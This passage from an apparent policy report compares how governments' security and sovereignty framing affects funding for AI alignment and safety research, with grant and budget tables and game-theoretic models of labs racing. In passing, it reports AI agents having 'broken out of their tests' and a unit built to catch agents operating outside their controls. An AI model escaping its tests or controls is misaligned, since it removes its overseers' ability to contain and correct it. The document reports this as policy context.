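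More than 300 applicants sought grants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, which an expert panel assessed before the institute chose 20. Judging by the projects' titles and the institute's short descriptions, about seven of the 20 deal with misinformation, privacy or work, and another seven with particular sectors, such as clinics and courts. Five concern how AI agents behave or make decisions, and one concerns secure computing. Only one project, Oxford's "AI and Hard Choices", is plainly close to alignment.

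The applicants wrote their proposals before the renaming, so the new name cannot have influenced their content. It could have influenced which proposals the institute selected, but the awards it announced under the security name still included two projects on privacy, a subject it dropped from its own research agenda. No project title mentions bias or discrimination.

### The security label on the Challenge Fund

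The UK government announced the Challenge Fund less than three weeks after the renaming. In the announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, officials said the fund would reinforce the institute's "renewed security focus" and asked for "clear, tangible security solutions". An alignment researcher who read only the announcement might have concluded that the fund did not cover their work.

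The fund's actual scope was much closer to ordinary safety research. Research Connect's grant listing, *AISI Challenge Fund*, gives the four priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. In the government's announcement, Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, described alignment and human oversight as key open questions in "technical AI safety". On its *Grants* page, the institute also welcomed proposals on other topics relevant to safe and secure AI.

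This looks like relabelling. The institute probably did not design a new research programme in under three weeks, and the security language is strongest in the announcement, where ministers explained the fund to the public. Applicants may still have responded to that language by emphasising adversaries or critical infrastructure in their proposals. Testing this would require comparing successful and unsuccessful proposals with the same researchers' earlier work.

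The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. The Alignment Project had opened two days earlier, with grants up to five times as large.

### What the Alignment Project paid for

The first of the Alignment Project's two research questions includes the phrase "collective security", but the rest of the call is an unusually direct request for alignment research. In a guide for researchers, the project said it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrated. It organised these areas as questions for particular disciplines and told readers to go straight to their own field.

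That format makes it cheaper to change topic, and may partly overcome the reluctance to switch that Myers found in medicine.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The Systemic Safety Grants had a similar success rate of 6.7%.

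The institute described three of the winning projects in detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. They are also studying whether designers can influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
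- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers might then be able to predict, and eventually choose, which solution a model will settle on.

LawZero would have worked on safe AI without the grant, because it was founded to do so. The economists are more likely to have changed topics because of their grants, although a list of awards cannot show what they would otherwise have studied.

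Some conditions worked against newcomers. The call welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) ruled out spending on training, because teams should already have the necessary skills. Doctoral students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. Such students are probably the cheapest researchers to redirect, so this restriction removed some of the fund's potential influence on the field.

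The institute also recommended that projects using its own money last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the fund in general. Applicants pointed out at a webinar that a university can easily spend four to six months hiring a postdoctoral researcher. The government's direct contribution was therefore better suited to people who already had jobs and could start at once, while the other funders' money could support a longer shift in research direction.

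### Who paid for it

The fund grew because it received more good applications than it could afford. After the first review, Irving wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and three other funders then joined, and the total rose by £12 million. Ministers welcomed the new money, but the shortage explains the increase better than anything they said about AI.

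The only publicly disclosed contribution is OpenAI's commitment of $7.5 million (£5.6 million), a grant that Renaissance Philanthropy helped to administer. That is 21% of the £27 million, almost half of the new money, and more than the Challenge Fund's entire budget.

The institute has named the other funders without saying how much each gave. The public ones include the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder. The private ones include Amazon, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. The public share can therefore only be estimated under different assumptions:

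| Assumption | Public money | Public share of £27m |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies gave everything that OpenAI did not | £21.4m | 79% |
| Public bodies gave all of the original £15m and none of the later £12m | £15m | 56% |
| As above, but £5m of the original sum was Amazon computing credits | £10m | 37% |

The 79% is too high, because Microsoft and other private funders gave something. The true share could be below 37%, because Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and others supported the original fund. The third row assumes that the £15 million included the credits Amazon offered at the launch. The UK government valued these credits at up to £5 million but did not say how it counted them. The British share is lower than the public share in every case, unless the Canadian and Australian bodies gave nothing.

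Sources differ on the fund's total. The parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) described a consortium distributing "up to £27m", while the institute later wrote that it had awarded over £27 million. Resolution, whose founders include people who ran the fund, calls it a £30 million project.

The uncertainty matters because a fund paid for mainly by companies and philanthropists is weaker evidence of what the British government wanted. But the government also contributed through the AI Security Institute's staff, who wrote the research questions, reviewed the first applications and helped shortlisted applicants refine their plans. The institute warned, though, that some funders might also score applications by their own methods, so private contributors may have had some say in which projects won.

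### The second round

In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round of the Alignment Project was "due to open this summer". A notice that the AI Security Institute (AISI) displayed in March also gave summer as the expected date. By August, AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* stated, without giving a reason, that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

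Staff departures are the most plausible explanation. Irving and two members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution in mid-2026, and more of their colleagues were to join them. Their team had run the first round. The institute's researchers assessed the initial applications, and each shortlisted applicant then worked with one of them for about three to four weeks. A team that had just lost its most senior people would have struggled to repeat this work.

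In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for leaving the AI Security Institute and praised it warmly, so there is little sign that political language drove him out. The institute has not closed the team, and in October it was advertising an alignment job leading work on the risks of AI agents and how to reduce them.

There are at least two other possible causes. The government broke up DSIT in July, which may have delayed a new call because the fund had taken applications through the department's website. The coalition could also have lacked money, because the first round had committed what it had raised. Private funders had other options by then, including Resolution itself, which received more than four times as much from Coefficient Giving as the Alignment Project had to distribute.

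A political retreat from alignment fits the evidence less well. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), Narayan told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government also said it would consider loss of control when strengthening its cyber security law. Ministers were paying more attention to the subject than before, though they treated it as a matter of national resilience.

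Most of the money announced since then is for other kinds of security. In October 2026, HM Treasury listed £415 million under the heading "AI Security", with £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber defence and £120 million for the institute. Even if the institute spent its entire increase on alignment, that would be only 29% of the total. The Treasury said the increase was for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants to outside researchers.

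The package includes a new £25 million challenge fund, but it is for companies and others working on AI and cyber security. The Cabinet Office has also promised details of support for AI verification, the study of how to check claims about how a system was developed and tested. That support might fund some alignment-related work. For now, ARIA is the more obvious public funder for alignment researchers to approach, since it listed Safeguarded AI funding as open in September 2026.

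### The United States

The nearest American equivalent to the Alignment Project was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in 2023. It funded research on how to ensure, with high confidence, that systems that learn from data are safe. The NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy shared the cost, and the British government later also used private money to expand a public scheme for safety research. The second application deadline passed in early 2024, a year before President Trump returned to office, so the policy language of 2025 cannot have influenced what researchers proposed.

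Trump's Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race for dominance, but it still recommended a technology programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control, and robustness (a model's ability to keep working properly under attack). DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was to lead the programme with the US centre and the NSF. Transformer noted that Britain launched the Alignment Project only a week later, and saw the two announcements as endorsements of the same research.

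The recommendation shows that language about an AI race and support for alignment can appear in the same document. But the plan set aside no money, and DARPA was already working in the field, with programmes begun in 2017 on explaining the decisions of AI systems and in 2019 on defending them against deception. Much of that work concerned systems far less capable than today's, but the military already knew why it was needed, since a commander cannot safely rely on a system that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can trick.

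The largest sum announced since the plan is for helping scientists use AI, not for alignment research. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, pledged $5 billion for research awards, datasets and facilities for this purpose (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Some of the awards could produce knowledge about how models work, but Kovac mentions no amount for making models safer.

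The $5 billion will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies rather than simply adding to the science budget, and Kratsios said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Members of Congress also asked about almost $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up. A new priority is therefore likely to displace existing research, even if nobody decides that this research is unimportant.

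In the summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also says its recommendations for the NSF, NIST and the weather agency support research that will "enhance American competitiveness". It lists AI alongside quantum information science and weather and climate research. This label doesn't show which AI problems the money will support, just as it presumably doesn't change what meteorologists study. The statement is also one committee's recommendation, not a final budget.

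Alignment research is also hard to measure from federal budgets, which have no standard line for it. A grant to prove that a robot's controller is safe may come from a programme on software, robotics or cyber security. A search for "alignment" would miss that grant, but searching for "safety" would also turn up research on bridges and laboratory chemicals.

### Grants that the government cancelled

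American political language affected research grants most directly in the fields of fairness and misinformation. In April 2025 the NSF said it would end awards that no longer fitted its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It also said it would not fund work against misinformation that the government could use to restrict Americans' protected speech. The agency cancelled more than a thousand grants across many subjects that spring, though a court later ordered it to restore some held by University of California researchers.

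The cancelled grants are much easier to interpret than most cases. Researchers lost money they had already won, and the agency gave the content of their work as the reason. This counts as displacement even for those who later found support elsewhere. But most of the cancelled grants had nothing to do with AI, so their number is weak evidence about AI safety research.

The administration objected to the research because it associated the work with discrimination and censorship, and it had used similar language when it demanded AI free from "ideological bias". It could have objected on the same grounds if China had no AI industry, so the cancellations also cannot be attributed to rhetoric about an AI race, sovereignty or security.

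The White House budget office has proposed regulations that would give political appointees the power to choose which research proposals federal agencies fund, according to Kovac. This could give official language more influence over grants, which is now limited by the scientists who review proposals. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have objected. Kratsios replied that the present system produces too few groundbreaking proposals and that NSF awards would still depend on merit.

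The effect on alignment research would depend on who held those posts. An appointee who took the Action Plan's recommendation seriously might favour research on control even when cautious reviewers objected, while another might reject anything with "safety" in the title. Applicants would have to guess what appointees wanted, and some would probably adjust their proposals to match the latest speech, which could make relabelling more common.

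### Alignment and social harms compared

After the renaming, British grant funding grew much more for alignment than for research on social harms. The first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants was worth at most £4 million, all of it for society's resilience to AI. The two later programmes were worth £32 million together, and only one of them, the Challenge Fund, made societal resilience a priority. If that fund divided its £5 million equally between its four priorities, societal resilience received £1.25 million, or 4% of the later total. Even if societal resilience received the whole £5 million, its share would be 16%.

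A subject can receive a smaller share of funding without receiving less money. Much of the £27 million came from companies and philanthropists who had chosen to support alignment and might have given nothing to a fund for misinformation research. Like NIAID's defence of its biodefence budget, this answers the charge that alignment took money from other subjects, but not the complaint that they received less attention.

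Some evidence suggests that funding for work on social harms also fell in absolute terms. The government announced £8.5 million for the Systemic Safety Grants, and the institute called the first awards "Phase 1". By the middle of 2025, its grants page listed applications as closed and did not mention another phase. The institute may have moved the unspent £4.5 million to the Challenge Fund, which opened next and was close to that size, though this is a guess from the amounts and dates. If it did, money that might have gone only to work on social harms was also open to three kinds of technical research.

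Research on how AI affects work has attracted public money more easily than research on bias or misinformation. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industries, more in one year than the government originally announced for the whole Systemic Safety scheme. John Healey, the chancellor, presented it as a response to the concerns of working people. A government that talks mainly about security can therefore still fund research on a social problem, at least when ministers expect voters to worry about it.

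## Sovereignty spending and the share that reaches safety research

Grants for alignment are small compared with what governments now spend on developing their own AI. Sovereignty programmes pay for computers, chips and support for domestic companies, often with budgets in the billions. Safety researchers might receive some of that money or lose funding to these programmes, but much of the spending may not affect them.

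### What sovereignty programmes buy

In December 2025 the House of Commons science committee asked Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, to define sovereign AI capability. Kendall (2025) replied that it meant ensuring the country had "what it needs to become a global leader in AI". This is closer to race framing than to sovereignty framing, since a country could lead the world in AI while buying all its chips abroad. The committee also asked how to measure this capability, and Kendall responded with a list of spending.

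The largest item was up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports promising British companies. Kendall also listed £250 million to give researchers and start-ups free computing, £137 million for AI in science, and up to £100 million to buy British AI hardware once it performed well enough. The unit's first commitments were £8 million for a drug discovery project and £5 million for a fellowship in AI for science. Kendall did not mention safety research in this answer, but the committee had not asked about it, and the British institute has its own budget.

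The UK government has since also announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including £750 million for a national supercomputer. The unit has become a venture fund. Its first stake was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, according to the government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*.

### How the money could help or starve safety research

The simplest risk is competition for one budget. In the 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury gave Kendall's department £2 billion for its whole AI plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that this included £240 million (12%) for the British institute and up to £500 million (up to 25%) for the Sovereign AI Unit. If the total is fixed, one can grow only if something else shrinks, but the Treasury can also raise the total, as it did in October 2026. Even when the programmes don't compete for money, they may compete for people,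 because an engineer who can run experiments on thousands of chips is useful to both a start-up and a safety team.

Shared computers could help safety researchers at universities. Studying how a model learns to deceive, for example, may require training or modifying many versions of it, which few universities can afford on a large scale. If safety researchers received 1% of the new British supercomputer's capacity, their share would have cost £7.5 million to build, more than the whole Challenge Fund.

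Safety researchers' access to computing time depends on who allocates it. IFA Magazine, a publication for financial advisers, reported that the government was doubling the computing power available to companies in the Sovereign AI Fund's portfolio through the AI Research Resource, the national pool of public computers. The government also plans to make that pool twenty times larger, so everyone could gain. But if the machines are full, giving time to start-ups will make researchers wait longer.

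Domestic models could also help because a government that invests in a developer could make thorough testing a condition of the investment, including access to the model's internal workings, instead of relying on the company's goodwill. But the government would then own part of a company that its own institute was testing, and a bad result could reduce the value of the public's stake. This conflict is still mostly hypothetical in Britain, since Callosum supplies infrastructure and does not compete with OpenAI.

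General research budgets may matter more than any of these programmes. UKRI, the main British research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, and its priorities include two areas that overlap with safety research: explainable AI and systems that keep a person involved in decisions. If 5% of the money paid for work that an alignment researcher would recognise, that would be £80 million, about three times the size of the Alignment Project, though it would not appear in a safety budget.

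### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced a package that combined safety, security and sovereignty. The government gave no total, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the individual sums and reached £621 million. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget, four days later, added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities. The table includes both, for a total of £685 million.

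| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £165m | 24% |
| Cyber defence, including public services | £154m | 22% |
| The British institute | £120m | 18% |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | 6% |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | 9% |
| Buying research and development from British AI companies | £60m | 9% |
| Chip design academy | £18m | 3% |
| Local partnerships, AI Economics Institute and a challenge prize | £68m | 10% |

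The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Koopman put the whole package at more than £700 million. The difference may come from the £10 million a year for research on jobs, which the table leaves out because the Treasury did not say how long the funding would last.

The fund, the procurement scheme and the chip academy are the three items that most clearly count as sovereignty spending, and together they receive £138 million, only a little more than the British institute receives. The institute's increase is also twice as large as the fund's, so sovereignty spending did not crowd out safety spending in this package.

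The share looks different over a longer period. Since 2025 the Treasury has promised the institute £360 million, counting both the Spending Review and the October increase. The hardware plan, the three October items and the original £500 million for Sovereign AI come to about £1.74 billion. That is roughly 21p for the institute for every pound for sovereignty. Some of these sums may overlap. For example, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced a procurement competition in August, and part of the £60 million in October could belong to it.

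The value of the institute's increase also depends on its duration, which HM Treasury did not give. Spread over three years, it would be £40 million a year, raising the institute's planned budget of £60 million by two-thirds. Over ten years, it would be £12 million a year.

None of the listed items is reserved for alignment. If the institute divided its increase equally among the eleven areas of its 2025 research agenda, alignment and control would together receive about £22 million, or 3% of the package. The Treasury's announcement is also consistent with the institute spending far more than that on them, or spending the whole increase on testing.

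The National Agentic Security Unit, which is not in the institute's budget, is the item closest to research on loss of control. It is supposed to detect AI systems that operate outside their intended controls and to respond to incidents. This is mainly emergency work, and the unit will not necessarily study why an agent misbehaves or how to train it differently. But its staff will need to know how to identify a misbehaving agent from a computer's records, which is a question for control researchers. Healey told MPs that the government's approach to AI rested on security and sovereignty, and this language did not prevent spending on loss of control.

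The language was probably not the main reason for the spending either. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the package with growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. A unit for catching runaway agents is an obvious response to such incidents.

Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, noted that the announcement followed a week in which software flaws had taken government websites offline across Europe. Those outages explain the cyber money less well than the timing suggests, because the Treasury is unlikely to have designed a £70 million centre in a week. But Narayan, the AI minister, also credited AI tools with uncovering 500 new flaws in some public bodies, and officials may have known about some of those for more than a week.

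The package includes £100 million of government money for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in computing, model access and technical support. The laboratory will therefore run largely on American models, even though the package is meant to reduce dependence on other countries. The British institute tests both companies' models, so the government will rely on the two companies for a flagship project while checking whether their products are safe.

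### Canada

Canadian ministers use stronger sovereignty language than British ones. Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that AI "could be weaponised against us" if Canada kept depending on technology it did not own, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. But Canada has not renamed its safety institute, and in June 2026 the government promised to expand it.

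The Canadian government also kept social harms on its agenda. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the industry ministry, ISED, promised to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias. Kyle had removed that subject from the British institute's mandate three months after the Canadian institute opened. A government can evidently talk about sovereignty without giving up on bias, so security framing or the politics of the ministers involved is more likely than sovereignty rhetoric to explain the British decision.

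The funding is much less balanced than the language. ISED promised the Canadian institute $50 million (all sums are in Canadian dollars) to track risks, do technical research and evaluate models. It is unclear whether all of this is new, because the government had already promised $50 million over five years to create the institute, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The ministry's word "expand" suggests a second payment, but the strategy does not mention the first.

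Computing receives far more. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* describes a budget of $2 billion over five years. OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP)* (2026) lists $705 million of this for a public supercomputer, up to $700 million for private data centres and $200 million for improving existing public machines. Torys (2026), a law firm that advises applicants, puts the supercomputer's cost higher, at up to $890 million over seven years, including operation. Even the lower figure is 14 times the institute's latest funding.

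The 2026 strategy added $700 million for access to computing and $500 million for a fund to help technology companies grow, according to New Space Economy, a business website. With these included, the institute receives about 3 cents per dollar of sovereignty spending if its two payments are separate, and less than 2 cents if they are the same money.

Safety researchers could still benefit from the rest. The Canadian government plans to fund nearly 200 research chairs through CIFAR, a research organisation, up from 130. If one in ten of the new chairs went to a safety researcher, the field would gain about seven senior posts, which is a lot for its size. CIFAR also runs the Canadian institute's programme for outside researchers. The supercomputer will be open to researchers and small companies, though the strategy does not set aside time on it for safety.

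Opposition politicians wanted more attention to safety. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* quotes Avi Lewis, the leader of the left-wing New Democrats, calling the strategy "light on the right guardrails". Melissa Lantsman, a Conservative, complained that it lacked real answers on safety, security and privacy. The low share for safety is therefore hard to explain by political hostility. Computers are expensive, and the government had committed most of the money for them two years earlier.

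### The European Union and India

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European companies could train advanced models. That year, the Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on evaluating loss of control.

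Comparing these two sums alone understates how much the EU does about safety. European law requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so companies have to pay for research that a British or Canadian institute might do with public money, and that spending does not appear in a public budget. The €20 billion was also a target that depended partly on other investors, whereas the €9 million was for contracts the Commission was ready to sign.

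India published an unusually clear breakdown of its AI spending. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about ₹104 billion, including ₹45.6 billion for computing, ₹19.7 billion for a centre to develop Indian models and ₹19.4 billion to finance start-ups. The "Safe and Trusted AI" component received ₹205 million, or 0.2% of the total.

The first projects under that heading covered subjects such as bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions and making a model forget data. India therefore spent a very small sum, mainly on the kinds of problems that the British institute had dropped or never taken up. In January 2025, India announced a safety institute under the same heading.

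The next table shows, for each case, the funding for the national safety institute, or its nearest equivalent, per 100 units of funding for computing, domestic models and domestic companies.

| Case | Safety | Sovereignty | Safety per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, October 2026 package | £120m | £138m | 87 |
| Britain, since 2025 | £360m | £1,738m | 21 |
| Canada, since 2024 | C$100m | C$3,200m | 3 |
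| India, 2024 programme | ₹205m | ₹84,770m | 0.2 |
| European Union, 2025 announcements | €9m | €20,000m | 0.05 |

The differences between the ratios are too large for accounting to explain all of them, but they are little evidence of the effect of rhetoric, because all four governments talk about sovereignty. Britain's ratio is high mainly because Sunak's government created a large institute in 2023, before most of the sovereignty money existed, and later ministers kept funding it. Britain has also bought less computing than the EU hopes to. A country could raise its ratio by cancelling a supercomputer, but that would not help safety researchers and might deprive some of a machine they could have used.

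### China

China's leaders have talked about technological self-reliance for longer than most Western governments have talked about sovereign AI, and American controls on chip exports gave them a practical reason to do so. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI. He also described the risks of the technology as unprecedented and asked for systems to monitor it, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

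China is a useful comparison because it takes part in the same rivalry but uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The change of vocabulary that worried British researchers could therefore not have happened there in the same form.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which opened in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its main tasks is to represent China in international discussions. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. The founders evidently expected foreign and domestic audiences to have different priorities, so a study of policy rhetoric that coded only the English name would misjudge the order of priorities within China.

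The ratio in the table cannot be meaningfully calculated for China, because national ministries, provinces, cities and state investment funds all pay for AI, and the members of the safety network have their own budgets. Counts of papers are a better guide.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found in its 2025 report on the state of AI safety in China that Chinese research output on the safety of the most advanced models had more than doubled in a year, to about 26 papers a month. American export controls were in force throughout that period, and the language of self-reliance was prominent. This is good evidence that an AI race does not necessarily shrink safety research.

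The doubling of Chinese safety papers is weak evidence that the race made the research grow. Chinese companies released far better models during the same period, many of them open, so researchers could study more capable systems cheaply. Chinese AI research was also growing overall. If the total number of AI papers had doubled as well, the share devoted to safety would have stayed about the same. A count also gives a minor variation on a known attack the same weight as a new alignment method.

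Coefficient Giving and other Western philanthropies probably explain much of the recent growth in alignment research in Britain and the United States, but they are unlikely to explain the growth in China. Something else must have contributed there, and the most obvious candidate is better models.

### Whether safety and sovereignty support each other

Some governments argue that they do not have to choose between sovereignty and safety. Canada's argument is that people will not use technology they consider dangerous, and that a country gets little benefit from owning AI it does not use. Safety therefore creates the demand that domestic companies need, and in ISED's words a country that protects its people "can move faster, not slower". HM Treasury made a similar case for the October package, which it said would give investors the confidence to build in Britain.

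The ministry has some evidence for the first step. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI, and half of Canadians see it as a threat to humanity. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% to do so by 2034.

But the strategy also contains evidence against it. Among businesses that had not adopted AI, 78% told the national statistics agency that they did not see how AI would benefit their goods or services. The ministry concludes that this is "not resistance" but "a translation problem". If so, a company that sees no use for AI will not buy it just because it has become safer.

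Greater public trust in AI would not necessarily require alignment research. The Canadian government plans a certification scheme for trustworthy products, labels for AI-generated content and stronger privacy laws. These could reassure the public even if nobody discovers how to control a highly capable system. People may also trust an untrustworthy system, especially if it is good at pleasing them. Wider adoption is therefore a better reason to fund visible assurance than alignment.

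A stronger version of the argument treats the ability to examine AI as part of sovereignty. A country that buys a foreign model and cannot test it has to rely on the supplier's claims about how it will behave. Building a domestic rival would cost billions, whereas a good testing institute costs tens of millions a year and can examine models from any country. The argument also supports research into how models work, because a tester who sees only a model's answers may miss problems those answers don't reveal. It would hold even for a country with no frontier developer.

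The October package fits this version fairly well, since the British institute received twice as much new money as the Sovereign AI Fund. Canada fits it badly, because Carney's government gives its institute only a few cents for each dollar of sovereignty spending, even though it has put evaluation in its strategy and, in a recent announcement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), promised to work with allies on research, talent and computing. Governments can evidently make the same argument and set very different budgets.

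Safety and sovereignty budgets can also rise together simply because a government is spending more on everything to do with AI. Periods when only one of them grew are more informative. While British ministers were setting up the £500 million Sovereign AI Unit, they planned to cut the institute's annual budget from £66 million to £60 million. They did not promise it a large increase until October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their tests. If concern for sovereignty had been enough to justify more safety funding, the institute should have been promised the increase before those incidents.

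## How AI companies' safety research responds to race language

Ministers can set a public institute's budget, but they do not decide what a company's safety team works on. Companies employ many of the field's researchers and control access to the strongest models. An academic can study deception in an open model, but only a company's staff and the outsiders it admits can study an unreleased model during training. If race language makes companies hurry, it could affect research that nobody else can do.

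However, AI companies would compete even if no politician had ever mentioned a race. Economists' models of that competition help show what government language could add to it.

### Competition between companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

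When more firms divide the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. A firm's caution helps only if that firm wins, and each extra rival makes this less likely. If a careless rival wins and causes a catastrophe, the cautious firm suffers too. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

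Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a less crowded market it can also reduce the risk, because firms then have enough to pursue both speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a government-sponsored developer that put safety first could also encourage private rivals to be more cautious. A sovereign AI programme meant to win a race would presumably not have that effect.

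The result depends on the assumptions that being first is enormously valuable and that resources spent on safety cannot also speed up development. The second assumption is doubtful for some alignment research, because a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, and a company might fund that work to compete. The assumption fits monitoring, slow testing and pauses much better.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar contest with illustrative numbers. In its example, three labs each devote half their computing to capability research and 5% to safety research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule limiting the share of computing that all three labs devote to capability research would stretch this to 69 months, giving safety knowledge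 more time to accumulate. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If the labs kept racing but each had to devote 25% of its computing to safety, the chance would still be 54%.

Gan took the 75% and 18-month figures from another group's scenario and set sensitivity to competition so that the labs would choose to race. The numbers therefore show what would follow from such a race, not how dangerous the real one is.

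Competition does not always lead to racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as alignment research or institutions improve. In the model, evenly matched firms both pause when they are slightly past the threshold but race when they are far past it. Both can still end up racing even if safety improves very fast.

### What rivals believe about each other

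Government language could change what companies believe about their competitors. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, starts from an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, each lab has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the lab with the best performance wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works without causing a disaster.

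In a made-up example, lab A's capability is 0.4 higher than lab B's, and both labs know it. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.5, unless there is a disaster, in which case both labs get nothing.

If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from letting A win. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, which would make winning worth less than 0.4, so B doesn't try. But if A chose 0.9, B could expect 0.45 from letting A win and almost 0.5 from overtaking with a safety level just under 0.5. A therefore stops at 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. In general, A's safety level is its lead divided by the difference between the values of winning and losing, up to a maximum of 1.

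| Case | A's lead | Value of losing | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Losing is worth nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B is closer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both changes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

Race language could have either effect, since politicians often describe losing as a calamity and the rival as close behind. It could do so even if the description is wrong. If A's lead is really 0.4 but A believes it is 0.2, A will still cut its safety level to 0.4. Emery and colleagues give the example of the wartime atomic bomb project, where some physicists had safety concerns but the American government put development first, partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress.

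National race language may affect competition between two companies in the same country differently. An American executive who fears a Chinese victory might mind less about losing to another American company, which would make both companies safer.

Armstrong and colleagues found that when rivalry is bitter enough, labs that know each other's capabilities create more risk than labs that know only their own. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. When chance matters more, public information is often safer, because labs that discover they are far apart stop neglecting safety. Closely matched labs may still race harder. The US centre's published evaluations of Chinese models could therefore calm or alarm American companies, depending on the size of the capability gap.

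### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some companies have written their rivals' behaviour into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers the possibility that another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, but only if it:

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
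- judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- admits publicly that it is making the adjustment
- keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to show this.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". OpenAI reasoned that a careless release by another developer would raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

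The clause refers to another developer and does not mention any country, so a model from Google could trigger it as easily as one from China. Commercial rivalry is enough to explain the clause.

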